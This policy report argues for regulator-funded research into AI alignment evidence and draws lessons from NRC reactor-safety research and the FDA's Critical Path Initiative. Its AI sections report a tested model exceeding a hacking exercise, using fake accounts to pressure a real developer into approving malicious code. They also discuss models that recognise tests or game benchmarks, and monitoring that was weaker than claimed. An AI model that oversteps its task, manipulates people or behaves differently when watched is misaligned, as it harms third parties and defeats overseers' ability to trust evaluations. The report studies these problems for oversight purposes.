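# Regulator-funded research to improve the evidence on AI alignment

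## Why a regulator pays for research and what alignment evidence lacks

Regulators mostly judge a product on evidence that its maker supplies. A drug company runs the trials or a reactor vendor runs the safety calculations, and officials decide based on the results. Their decision can be no better than the methods behind those results, so some regulators have paid for research to improve the methods, and sometimes to check a company's results independently. The same need now arises for artificial intelligence, because an authority that had to approve an advanced AI model would have to judge evidence about its alignment, which is how reliably the model pursues what its developers and users intend. The methods that produce this evidence are immature, and many come from the companies that train the models.

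The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this kind of work regulatory science, which its *Science and Research Special Topics* defines as work on "new tools, standards, and approaches to assess the safety, efficacy, quality, and performance" of what the agency regulates. An agency might, for example, look for a blood test that gives earlier warning of liver damage. Confirmatory research is narrower. It is done by or for a regulator to check the methods and data an applicant relies on. A nuclear regulator could use different software to repeat a company's calculation of how a reactor core heats up and see whether the result holds.

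For AI, most of the evidence comes from evaluations, which are tests that researchers run on a model. Capability evaluations test what a model can do when it tries, such as break into a computer network. Propensity evaluations test what it tends to do when left to choose, including whether it deceives the person it works for or exceeds its authority. Interpretability research studies a model's internal computations to explain or predict its behaviour. Reviewers might one day use it to learn why a model behaved well in a test.

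Propensities are harder to measure than capabilities. One successful break-in proves that a model can break in, but many tests without misbehaviour don't prove that it never will misbehave. If a model misbehaves in none of 100 independent test runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be about 3%, since a model with that rate would get through 100 runs cleanly about one time in twenty. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes roughly three million clean runs. These limits hold only if the tests resemble real use and the model does not treat them differently. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness.

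In 2026 a capability test produced propensity evidence by accident. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave a hacking exercise to Claude Mythos 5, a model from the US developer Anthropic. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had left internet access on, as was then its normal practice, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards used on Anthropic's general-release models. In nine of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and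 the institute disagree about whether this is because training improved or because the models recognised the test. A regulator would need to know which, because scores that come from recognising a test are weak evidence of behaviour outside it.

The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks the problem is general. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" and says even that is generous. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training just taught the models to game them. Much of the current policy discussion is about having outside auditors verify companies' safety claims, but Cotra worries that companies do not yet make claims structured enough to verify.

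### Reasons for a regulator to pay

A test method is a public good. Once someone has shown that a test predicts real behaviour, everyone can use the finding, and one developer's use of it doesn't stop others from using it. So whoever pays for the work gets only a small part of the benefit. Suppose a validation study, which checks whether a test result predicts the real outcome it stands for, costs £10 million and is worth £3 million to each of five developers and £20 million to the public. The study is worth £35 million in total, but no developer would pay for it alone because each would gain only £3 million.

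Developers do publish evaluation methods, for the sake of their reputation or out of real concern, so the argument implies that they will do too little of this work, not that they will do none. The five developers could also fund the research jointly, since in the example they would gain £15 million between them by spending £10 million. But they would choose studies by their value to developers, without counting the public's £20 million. Public money has already paid for at least one widely shared tool, Inspect, the UK institute's open-source software for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it.

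Some methods may hurt a developer commercially, since a better test for deception can delay a product that a weaker test would help to sell. This can distort the evidence even if nobody cheats. Suppose a flawed model has a 20% chance of passing any one test, and its developer can choose which of five independent tests to rely on. The chance that the model passes at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A regulator can bring this back to 20% by naming the test in advance, but it has to know which tests are good. The UK government complained of roughly this situation when it set up its institute. Its *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* noted that developers' own safety research had no common standard of quality or consistency. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the institute, said in an interview for The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), "Companies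 can’t be left to mark their own homework."

Developers also know far more about their models than a reviewer does. METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, faced this problem in the autumn of 2026, after Anthropic had given it extensive access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it might help other developers. A regulator with legal powers could partly solve this problem by demanding the evidence and keeping it confidential.

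METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about it too. Legal powers would not resolve that uncertainty. Research is needed where the developer does not know the answer either. If alignment evidence were merely hidden, a disclosure rule would be cheaper and a research budget would be hard to justify.

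Reviewers need expertise as well, or they cannot question what they read. Someone who has built a propensity test and seen it fail will ask different questions about a company's results than someone who has only read about such tests. When it founded the institute, the UK government argued more broadly that governments can respond effectively to AI only if they understand it better than they do today. A research programme is one way to bring in people with experience of building these tests, or at least to establish contact with them.

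An ordinary science council could fund the same projects instead of the regulator. But the regulator knows which decision the evidence has to support, and academic funders tend to reward new ideas over the slow work of checking whether an existing test predicts anything. The drawback of regulator funding is that an agency that has paid for a method may grow attached to it and be slow to drop it.

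### Four ways to spend the money

A regulator can run its own laboratory. The AI Security Institute works partly this way, with staff doing in-house research on what it calls the science of evaluations, which aims to make measurements of advanced models accurate and robust enough for decisions. The same people then learn how a test fails and advise the government. However, the state must compete with companies that pay more to hire them.

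Under a contract, the regulator still sets the research question, and a university or private laboratory does the work. The regulator can buy skills it needs for only a year or two, but the contractor keeps the experience when the contract ends.

With open grants, the researchers propose the questions. Officials may get ideas they would never have thought to commission, but also good papers that don't help with any decision they have to make. The UK institute already makes such grants alongside its laboratory work.

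The regulator can also pool its money with an industry, another ministry or other governments. It then has more to spend and can draw on its partners' knowledge, but it no longer chooses the projects alone. If the partners include the companies whose products the research will be used to assess, the rules for choosing projects matter at least as much as the amount of money.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the UK institute should not become a research funder. They say its technical staff are its most critical asset and should work where the institute can add something nobody else can. That is a fair objection to running a large grants office inside a testing body, but it doesn't weaken the case for funding the research. They still want the institute to help set research priorities on topics such as verification, in partnership with ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research.

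### The state of the evidence in late 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an example of what a developer might give a regulator. It covers several kinds of danger, and its section on misalignment rests on a chain of eight claims. One is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to act without detection. Another is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment throughout its behaviour without the company knowing. Anthropic supports this second claim with experience with its earlier models, experiments with training processes it designed to be adversarial, a look at the training these models received, and its own alignment assessment.

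Each support alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several modest supports can justify a strong conclusion, but only to the extent that they would fail for different reasons. A model that behaves better whenever it recognises a test could undermine both the alignment assessment and the good record of earlier models. Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations, that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes and that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow.

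Anthropic had also become less sure of itself. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which reads the 186-page report from a security perspective, notes that the risk rating for misalignment had risen from "very low" to "low". It adds that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI's ability to automate AI research had saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the top for the tests to measure further progress.

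In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

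The argument that models are too limited to cause a catastrophe weakens as models improve, and METR already saw signs of this in a neighbouring part of the same report. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Once the capability argument no longer holds, only the evidence about alignment remains, and Jurkovic and colleagues found that evidence lacking.

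METR's review carries limited weight by itself. METR describes it as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any passage, but it redacted nothing, and METR kept its conclusions. Weak evidence of alignment is also not evidence of misalignment. Still, an authority deciding from this report would have had to approve the models mainly because of what they could not yet do.

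A month later, on 29 November 2026, the directors of the UK institute, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), briefed the British prime minister on the growing risks from AI in a four-page letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter the next day. That afternoon he told a parliamentary committee, drawing on conversations with the institute and the heads of AI companies, that AI development might soon involve little or no human work. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives his view that AI could then improve itself in ways that people cannot fully understand or be sure of controlling.

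Burnham called for international agreement on four "guardrails". One is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. Another is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. Both depend on a way of measuring alignment that outsiders can trust, and METR had just said it was not confident that one leading developer's methods would pick up a higher risk. The institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting. It can write a standard requiring a propensity test quite quickly, but the research to show that the test predicts anything will probably take longer.

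### Safety institutes are not regulators

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without power to license or ban them. The British one describes itself as a research organisation within a government department, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries. The British institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading US developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and access resumed 17 days later. Burnham's statement in November offered companies the institute's help with independent evaluation but still did not require them to accept it.

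A regulator that pays for a better test can use the result in decisions it already has to make. It can accept the method for a stated purpose, require applicants to use it, and refuse those who fail. A safety institute can publish the same result and hope that developers adopt it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists what Britain lacks, including statutory power over access to models, independent verification of safety claims, and a power to stop a dangerous system.

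The other difference is access to models. Research on propensity tests needs advanced models, preferably before release and sometimes with the safeguards off, as the institute had for Mythos 5. A regulator can make access a condition of approval, while the institute relies on companies' goodwill. This has some advantages, since a company may speak more freely to a body that cannot ban its product. But a study of how a model's tendencies change from one version to the next needs every version, and the companies currently decide which versions the institute sees.

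## Reactor safety research at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the country's civilian reactors and has had its own research office since it opened in 1975. Congress created the office because the previous regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), was eager to promote reactors and could postpone the experiments its officials needed to judge reactor safety.

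### One agency with two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the AEC to run the weapons programme, encourage commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, which Walker and Wellock (2010) wrote for the NRC, concludes that these jobs proved incompatible inside one agency. The conflict was apparent by 1956, when a group of utilities applied to build a new type of reactor near Detroit. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), found too little information to conclude that the plant would be safe. The AEC granted the construction permit anyway. According to Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, the AEC's chairman had agreed, before the review was finished, to attend the groundbreaking.

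Reactors then grew in size much faster than the industry gained experience with them. Utilities ordered 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, most of them far larger than any in operation. A reactor core keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because its radioactive material continues to decay, so a core that loses its cooling water can melt. In a small plant, experts trusted the containment building to hold the radioactivity even if the core melted. They could not be sure of this in a large plant, and in 1967 an AEC task force acknowledged that a melting core might breach the containment. Public safety now depended heavily on the emergency core cooling system, which pumps water into the core if a pipe breaks.

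The AEC had very little experimental evidence that these systems worked. Since the early 1960s it had planned to build a small reactor in Idaho, the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), to find out what happens when a reactor loses its coolant, but the project kept falling behind schedule. The ACRS and the AEC's own regulatory staff complained, but the AEC moved money from LOFT and other safety research to the fast breeder reactor, a design that makes more fuel than it burns and that the AEC's chairman called a national priority.

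In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran the semiscale tests, small preliminary experiments for LOFT. They heated a simulated core electrically, let the water escape through a break, and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure in the vessel blocked the coolant, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break without reaching the core.

This result did not show that real plants would fail, because the simulated core was 9 inches long, against 144 inches in a power reactor, and the water flowed through quite different channels. But nobody had predicted it, and that cast doubt on the calculations the AEC used to approve plants. Walker and Wellock report that the AEC tried to keep the tests quiet, even from its congressional oversight committee, while it rushed out interim rules in June 1971. The rules in effect limited how much heat a reactor could generate, so some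 plants would have to run at lower power.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the AEC, called the rules vague, and scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of its doubts. The AEC held public hearings from January 1972 to the summer of 1973, hoping to settle the technical questions. The hearings let critics cross-examine the AEC's staff and laboratory engineers, and several engineers testified that they did not trust the existing calculations. The regulators had no separate research programme to address these doubts.

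The rules that followed, at the end of 1973, capped the calculated temperature of the fuel cladding at 2,200 °F. Cladding is the thin metal tube around the uranium fuel. At high temperatures it reacts with steam and turns brittle, so it may shatter when cold water reaches it. Regulators did not know how hot the cladding would get, so they required companies to use pessimistic assumptions in the calculation. For example, companies had to assume that the core gave off 20% more decay heat than the standard estimate.

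### The office Congress created

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 split the AEC. Safety regulation went to the NRC. Promotion and reactor development went to a new energy agency, which became part of the Department of Energy (DOE) in 1977. The Act also required the NRC to have an Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research. Under OpenJurist's *42 USC 5845*, the office's duties are to recommend the research that the NRC needs for licensing and related regulation, and to carry it out or contract for it. The commissioners appoint and can remove the office's director.

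Congress wanted the NRC to have an "independent capability" to develop and analyse safety information, as quoted in the agency's *Research Activities FY 2015–FY 2017* (2016). It did not give the NRC large laboratories. Other federal agencies must supply research services at the NRC's expense and give it access to their facilities. Most of the work therefore stayed in the national laboratories of the energy department, the successor to the part of the AEC that promoted nuclear power. The NRC now chose the questions and controlled its own research money. That control was enough to stop a breeder programme from taking the money.

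Companies must produce the evidence that their plants are safe, and the NRC checks it. West, Thomas and Iyengar, who all worked in the NRC's research office, write in *A Strong and Viable Technical Service Organization to Meet Current and Future Regulatory Challenges* that the main aim of the research is to be able to confirm or refute the industry's analyses. The NRC does not develop reactors to sell or promote, but it does more than check companies' analyses. A 1977 amendment required it to plan projects on new or improved safety systems, and the research office also studies problems that may come up in future licensing, which it calls anticipatory research.

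Separating the agencies did not change everyone's attitudes. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and let coolant escape. Longstreth and colleagues recount that the presidential commission that investigated found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy" in key NRC offices. The accident also showed a weakness in the research agenda. The core cooling dispute had focused attention on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but the leak at Three Mile Island was small and the operators misunderstood it. A research programme built around the failure experts are already arguing about can neglect a more likely one.

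### From the LOFT experiments to a new rule

LOFT finally ran about 50 experiments between 1976 and 1985. It was a working 50-megawatt reactor with the main parts of a commercial plant and about one-fiftieth of the volume. The semiscale rig, which researchers had since improved, was a 1/1,500 scale model heated by electricity instead of nuclear fuel. The NRC described the work in *NRC Safety Research in Support of Regulation* (1986), which it wrote after Congress asked what its research had contributed.

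No one would break a main pipe in a full-size commercial reactor as a test, so the NRC needed computer programs, called codes, to predict from experiments how a real plant would behave. A code divides the reactor's cooling system into many small volumes and calculates how water, steam and heat move between them. Researchers first study single processes in separate experiments, such as how fast steam removes heat from a hot rod, and write the results into the code as equations. Then they use the code to simulate a whole-system experiment like LOFT and compare the results with the instrument readings. If the code's calculations match experiments at several scales, there is some reason to trust it at full size.

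The large-break tests were a demanding check on the codes. In test L2-3, in 1979, the hottest measured cladding reached about 1,190 °F. It got no hotter partly because water swept back through the core early in the test and rewetted the rods. The 1973 rules did not let companies count on this early rewetting, so the test suggested that the rules were too pessimistic. But the coolant pumps kept running during L2-3. In test L2-5, in 1982, the operators shut the pumps off almost at once, and the cladding reached about 1,480 °F. In a 1984 test with higher power and less emergency water, it reached roughly 1,800 °F.

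All these temperatures were below the 2,200 °F limit, but a commercial plant is about fifty times larger, so they could not show on their own that it would also stay below the limit. They were useful for testing the codes. They also showed why the NRC could not simply drop the pessimistic assumption about rewetting. The core rewetted early under some conditions and stayed dry for longer under others, so a realistic calculation had to predict which would happen.

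In 1988 the NRC changed the rule. Companies could keep using the old pessimistic method, or they could calculate the accident as realistically as possible and state the uncertainty. If they chose the realistic method, they had to show a high probability that the cladding would stay below 2,200 °F. The limit stayed the same, but companies could now use a different kind of evidence to show that they met it. The NRC could allow this because it had spent years finding out how wrong the codes might be.

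A company that no longer had to combine pessimistic assumptions could often justify running its fuel harder. The NRC's 1986 report cites an industry estimate that this would save $3 million to $6 million per plant per year, with no loss of safety. The estimate came from a manager at Westinghouse, which sold reactors, so it is best read as a sign that the industry wanted the change.

### Why 59 calculations can be enough

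NRC guidance from 1989 accepted 95% as a "high probability". The usual standard became 95/95, meaning that a company should have 95% confidence that at least 95% of the possible outcomes are below the limit. The confidence level is needed because a company runs the code only a limited number of times and might miss the bad outcomes by chance.

To meet the standard, analysts list the uncertain inputs, such as the decay heat or the size of the break, and give each a range of plausible values with probabilities. For each run, they draw a random value for each input and calculate the peak cladding temperature. They then look at the highest temperature from all the runs.

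Let T be the temperature that 95% of all possible runs would stay below. Any single run has a 0.95 chance of falling below T, so the chance that all N runs do is 0.95^N. The chance that at least one run reaches T is therefore 1 − 0.95^N. This is about 0.949 with 58 runs, just under 0.95, and 0.9515 with 59. If the highest of 59 runs is below 2,200 °F, the company can say with 95% confidence that T is below 2,200 °F.

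The method works regardless of how many inputs are uncertain or how the temperatures are distributed. However, the highest of 59 results can be unusually high by chance, which may make a safe plant look unsafe. Analysts can use the second-highest result instead, but then they need 93 runs for the same confidence.

They must also choose the number of runs beforehand. If slightly more than 5% of a plant's possible outcomes are above the limit, the plant should fail, but it still has nearly a 5% chance of passing with one set of 59 runs. If the company may try five sets and submit the best, the chance rises to about 22%. A developer likewise raises its chance of passing if it picks the most favourable of several alignment tests.

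The same arithmetic applies to clean test runs of an AI model, but in both cases the result depends on how well the test represents the real world. If a reactor code leaves out an important physical process, all 59 runs leave it out, and more runs would not help. LOFT was meant to find such omissions. Reactor researchers had a big advantage because steam behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, whereas an AI model might behave differently if it recognises an evaluation.

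### Who pays and who checks

Congress at first funded the NRC from general taxation. In 1990 it told the agency to recover almost its whole budget from the companies it licensed. It later reduced the share to 90%, and since 2021 the law has excluded certain activities from the calculation. Companies pay hourly fees when the NRC reviews their applications, and annual fees towards work not tied to any one application, including much of the research. The companies do not choose the research projects, so the annual fee works much like a research levy.

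Charging reactor owners for research makes it harder to justify work on future problems. An owner of an old reactor can reasonably ask why it should pay to prepare the NRC for a competitor's new design. In 2000 and 2001 the NRC put such questions to a 17-member panel from industry, universities, Congress, public-interest groups and elsewhere. The NRC's *Role and Direction of Nuclear Regulatory Research* (2001) reports that several members thought general taxation should pay for anticipatory research. The summary also described funding as dangerously low after a decade of cuts. Members who estimated the shortfall put it between $4 million and $12 million a year.

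At that time about 80% to 90% of the research budget went to requests from the NRC's other offices, mostly for help with current licensing. By 2016 the research office had about 220 staff and typically spent around $50 million a year on outside contracts, on top of staff costs. Over three-quarters of its activities still came from requests by the regulatory offices, and only a small amount of its work was aimed five to ten years ahead. Responding to requests keeps research useful for decisions, but an office that mainly works on current questions may be badly prepared when applicants propose something new.

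The NRC has saved money by sharing experiments. It ran one cooling-test facility with General Electric and the industry's Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), and another with the reactor maker Babcock & Wilcox, its customers and EPRI. It also works with other countries, including through the Halden reactor project in Norway. In 1982, a ten-nation group that included the NRC took over the LOFT reactor. According to West and colleagues, the NRC usually lets partners help pay for a shared experiment and use the data, but it interprets the data and makes regulatory decisions itself.

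The NRC and the nuclear industry can alternate roles in research, as they did on the problem of clogged drains. After a pipe break, emergency pumps draw water from a sump at the bottom of the containment building, and debris can block the flow. The NRC first ran small studies to see whether chemical reactions in the water might make this worse. After finding that they might, it investigated the problem with the industry. It then ran a larger programme of its own, which identified further questions that the companies had to research themselves. The companies contributed throughout, but the NRC knew enough to say when their work was incomplete.

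The ACRS, which advises the commissioners on safety and licensing, still provides outside review and usually examines the major research products. The research office also has its reports reviewed internally and by other experts. The 2001 panel thought the committee gave excellent advice on research but that its members were overloaded. The panel suggested that a broader group of experts review the whole programme every two or three years.

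### Was the research worth it?

The research was slow, with about 17 years passing between the semiscale surprise and the 1988 rule. Some of the delay came from the AEC's neglect of LOFT before the NRC existed, and some was probably unavoidable, since researchers had to build a reactor, run the tests and then correct the codes. Meanwhile, the NRC could keep licensing reactors by requiring pessimistic calculations and limits on power, then relaxing them as knowledge improved. The companies therefore bore part of the cost of ignorance, which gave them a reason to support the research.

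The 2001 panel also blamed the NRC's own procedures. Contracts with universities and private firms took so long to arrange that the office relied on national laboratories, some of which had ageing and expensive facilities. Members wanted the NRC to arrange contracts faster and to state the conditions for ending each major project.

The NRC's best argument on cost is that its research removed unnecessary requirements as well as adding new ones. For instance, its rules had assumed that a large pipe might snap in two without warning, so plants installed massive restraints to stop the broken ends from whipping about. Experiments in which researchers bent and broke pipes showed that a serious crack would leak enough for operators to notice it long before the pipe snapped. The restraints also got in the way of inspections and exposed workers to more radiation, so they may have made plants less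 safe. Other research showed that eight older reactors with vulnerable welds did not need to shut down immediately. But the NRC also tightened its rules on hydrogen explosions in 1985, after Three Mile Island and later experiments showed that its earlier assumptions were wrong.

These examples come from "Selected Highlights", a report the agency wrote to explain its spending, so they provide little information about unsuccessful projects. Only some of the office's conclusions in them were ones the industry wanted, which is some evidence of independence.

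The complaint about duplication is harder to answer, because a check always duplicates something. The NRC may repeat an applicant's mistake if it uses the same code and data, but it wastes money if it rebuilds everything. Most of the 2001 panel favoured more cooperation with industry, and the panel's summary said the research office need not start or manage every project it relied on, provided that it helped to plan them and set their objectives. The panel also wanted the office to remain able to verify data independently. The panel did not seek a consensus, and it included people from the companies that paid the fees. Its proposed compromise still seems sensible, because sharing an expensive experiment does less harm to independence than sharing the interpretation of its results.

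### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered an overhaul of the NRC. *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), Executive Order 14300, accuses the agency of guarding against remote risks without weighing the harm of having less nuclear power. It requires the NRC to reorganise with staff cuts and to decide on any new reactor within 18 months, a deadline enforced by caps on the fees the agency may recover. It also cuts the ACRS to the legal minimum and tells it to concentrate on issues that are truly novel or noteworthy.

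The research office survived. The NRC's page on the *Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research* lists a single division for engineering and risk analysis, which were separate divisions about a decade earlier. It also lists a division for analysing reactor systems, which still develops codes and checks them against experiments. The office now runs the agency's technical training as well, and it was due to get a new director in July 2026. The organisation chart does not show how much research money or expertise remains.

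The effect of Executive Order 14300 on evidence is clearest in a rule that the NRC finalised on 22 October 2026 for designs that the DOE or the Pentagon has already authorised and tested in a demonstration reactor. The order told the NRC to look only at new risks from commercial use and not to revisit risks that those departments had addressed. When the NRC proposed the rule in April, the head of its advanced reactor office said in a press release that it would build on the departments' work, "not repeat it".

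The final text, *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized* (2026), lets applicants cite an earlier authorisation as evidence that a design's safety features work. They must identify how the authorisation meets the NRC's requirements and address any changes in the design, its function, its hazards, its site or the safety assumptions behind it. For example, a reactor tested at a remote government site may have relied on a distance from the public that a commercial plant near a town would not have. The applicant can still use the earlier test, but has to show that it applies to the new conditions.

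Supporters of the change, including the reactor companies Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, consider the traditional route slow and expensive. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, fear that the change could bypass independent civilian review, partly because some military or DOE data may be secret. The anti-nuclear group NIRS (2026) and its allies argued in joint comments that the proposal changed the safety standard itself. The NRC replied that nothing in the rule lets it skip an independent review, and that it had added wording to make clear that the standard stayed the same, as Wilkinson (2026) reports in *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*.

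The NRC has some ways to assess the basis for another department's authorisation of a reactor. Guidance from December 2025 allows its staff to observe the Department of Energy's and the Pentagon's safety reviews, ask questions and comment, according to E&E News' *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews*. Further guidance, which took effect on 23 November 2026, sets out the NRC's requirements for applicants in certain basic areas of reactor safety, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026).

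Reusing good test data is sensible, and the NRC has relied on experiments at DOE laboratories since 1975. But the NRC helped set the questions for LOFT, whereas a department that wants the technology to succeed may have chosen the tests for a demonstration reactor. The NRC then has to decide whether those tests are enough, and it needs experienced staff to notice what they left out. Wilkinson reports that the agency has been losing people unusually fast and that the White House's budget proposal for 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May that those who had left were the most senior and experienced, and that interns and fellows would replace them.

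## Drug-testing research at the US Food and Drug Administration

The FDA decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. It employs many scientists, but Congress never gave it a counterpart to the NRC's research office. When the FDA concluded in 2004 that drug-testing methods were out of date, it had very little money to improve them. It worked mainly through partnerships with companies, universities and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. It could also declare that any company may rely on a test method for a stated purpose, which did not require a large budget.

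### The 2004 diagnosis

In the early 2000s companies were submitting fewer new drugs for approval, although spending on medical research had been rising for years. The FDA's *Innovation or Stagnation* (2004) attributes much of this to testing methods. Scientists were using genetics and molecular biology to discover drugs, but developers still tested them with decades-old methods for animal studies and clinical measurements. Animal studies protected the first human volunteers well, but they often missed the problem that later ended a drug's development. One company estimated that it had lost more than $2 billion in ten years on drugs that failed in clinical trials because they damaged the liver. A drug entering its first human trials had an 8% chance of reaching the market, compared with about 14% historically.

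The FDA called the route from a promising compound to an approved product the "critical path", and its effort to improve the tests along that route became the Critical Path Initiative. When some people wanted the agency to lower its safety standards instead, the FDA replied that imprecise tests make regulators more cautious, so better tests could remove bad drugs earlier and get good ones approved sooner.

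A few years later, this caution delayed a new drug that the FDA agreed was effective. Paul Watkins, a drug-safety researcher, described the case at a workshop summarised in the Institute of Medicine's *The Urgent Need for Regulatory Science* (2011). Two of the 4,000 patients in the drug's late trials had abnormal liver results, and nobody could tell whether this was a warning of rare, severe liver damage. The company therefore had to run another study, in which 20,000 patients would take the drug or a comparison treatment for a year, and the delay would use up about three years of the drug's patent. A test that could identify the patients at risk might have answered the question for far less money.

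The 2004 figures show that more drugs were failing, but not that poor tests were the reason. If companies had moved on to harder diseases, failures would have risen even with perfect tests. In *The FDA Critical Path Initiative and Its Influence on New Drug Development*, Woodcock and Woosley (2008) acknowledge that others blamed companies' business decisions, the FDA's own requirements, or immature genetic methods. Woodcock was a senior FDA official and Woosley ran an institute that depended on the initiative, so neither was neutral.

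Their explanation of why the methods had stagnated is more convincing. They quote the FDA's view that "no one is charged" with improving them. The NIH funded new biology, so universities studied that, while companies wanted products. The FDA had neither the duty nor the funding to improve the methods, and much of the work was too large for a single laboratory or firm.

The FDA had knowledge that nobody else had, because companies rarely publish the details of drugs that fail. The agency sees the data from all of them and can notice when several run into the same problem. But Woodcock and Woosley admit that most of its huge collection of animal and human test results was in a form that researchers could not use.

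The agency could also bring competitors together. In one case, researchers believed that digital mammography would find breast cancer more accurately than X-ray film. Testing this required a trial with 40,000 patients, which no company could run. The FDA proposed that four companies each study 10,000 patients under the same protocol, and the National Cancer Institute agreed to conduct the trial. Each company could use the results for its own machine, and the pooled data could show whether digital mammography was more accurate than film. The companies and the cancer institute shared the cost.

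### Small sums from many sources

At first the FDA had no separate budget for the initiative. In January 2006, nearly two years after the report, *What Ever Happened to Critical Path* (2006), an article in the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive, asked what had become of the initiative. Woodcock answered that "a lot of things worth doing can't happen quickly." Later that year the FDA published a list of 76 projects that could improve the testing and use of medical products.

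The first request for dedicated money was for $6 million and six staff in fiscal 2007, according to Pink Sheet's *President’s Budget Paves The Critical Path With $6 Mil. Request* (2006). The request for 2008 was nearly $6.7 million, which Woosley called "far less than is needed" in FDAnews' *Administration's Commitment to Critical Path in Budget Falls Short, Sources Say*. Congress gave $7.5 million, and over $3.5 million of that went to outside contractors, according to an FDA fact sheet.

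The agency's budget that year, excluding user fees and rent, was about $1.5 billion, so the initiative received about half of one per cent. A panel of 33 outside experts had already warned that decades of underfunding had left the FDA unable to keep up with science. Members of Congress asked what it would cost to fix this, and the panel replied in the FDA Science Board's *FDA Science and Mission at Risk* (2008) that Critical Path alone should get another $100 million a year by 2013. The panel had no access to the FDA's internal estimates, so it relied on its members' professional judgement. Several members had run research at drug companies, which stood to gain from a faster and better-informed regulator. Still, even a tenth of the proposed increase would have been more than Congress provided for the initiative in 2008.

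The Critical Path Institute (C-Path) is a non-profit organisation that opened in Tucson, Arizona, in 2005 to bring drug companies and the FDA together. Although the FDA needed its work, much of its early money came from within Arizona. C-Path's *Annual Reports* page records more than $10 million in pledges from the local community over five years and a further $14 million from the state's science foundation. Later, about a third of its income came from federal grants, a third from private foundations and a third from companies' membership fees.

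C-Path's best-known early project was the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium. Drug companies had each developed private methods for spotting harmful drugs before human trials, but they had no good way to find out whether a competitor's method was better. In 2006 five large companies agreed to share theirs (Drug Discovery Online, *FDA And The Critical Path Institute Announce Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*, 2006). Within a few years the consortium had 16 companies. The FDA advised the consortium but did not join it, which kept some distance between the agency and a group whose methods it would later have to judge.

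In 2010 the FDA and the NIH invited researchers to propose projects in regulatory science. The agencies awarded $9.4 million over three years to four projects (NIH, 2010), of which the FDA contributed about $950,000. One project, at Harvard, was to build a miniature model of the heart and lungs for testing drugs. Another looked for a way to predict eye irritation. The FDA helped fund research costing almost ten times what it paid, but a partner that provides 90% of the money is likely to have a large say in which research is funded.

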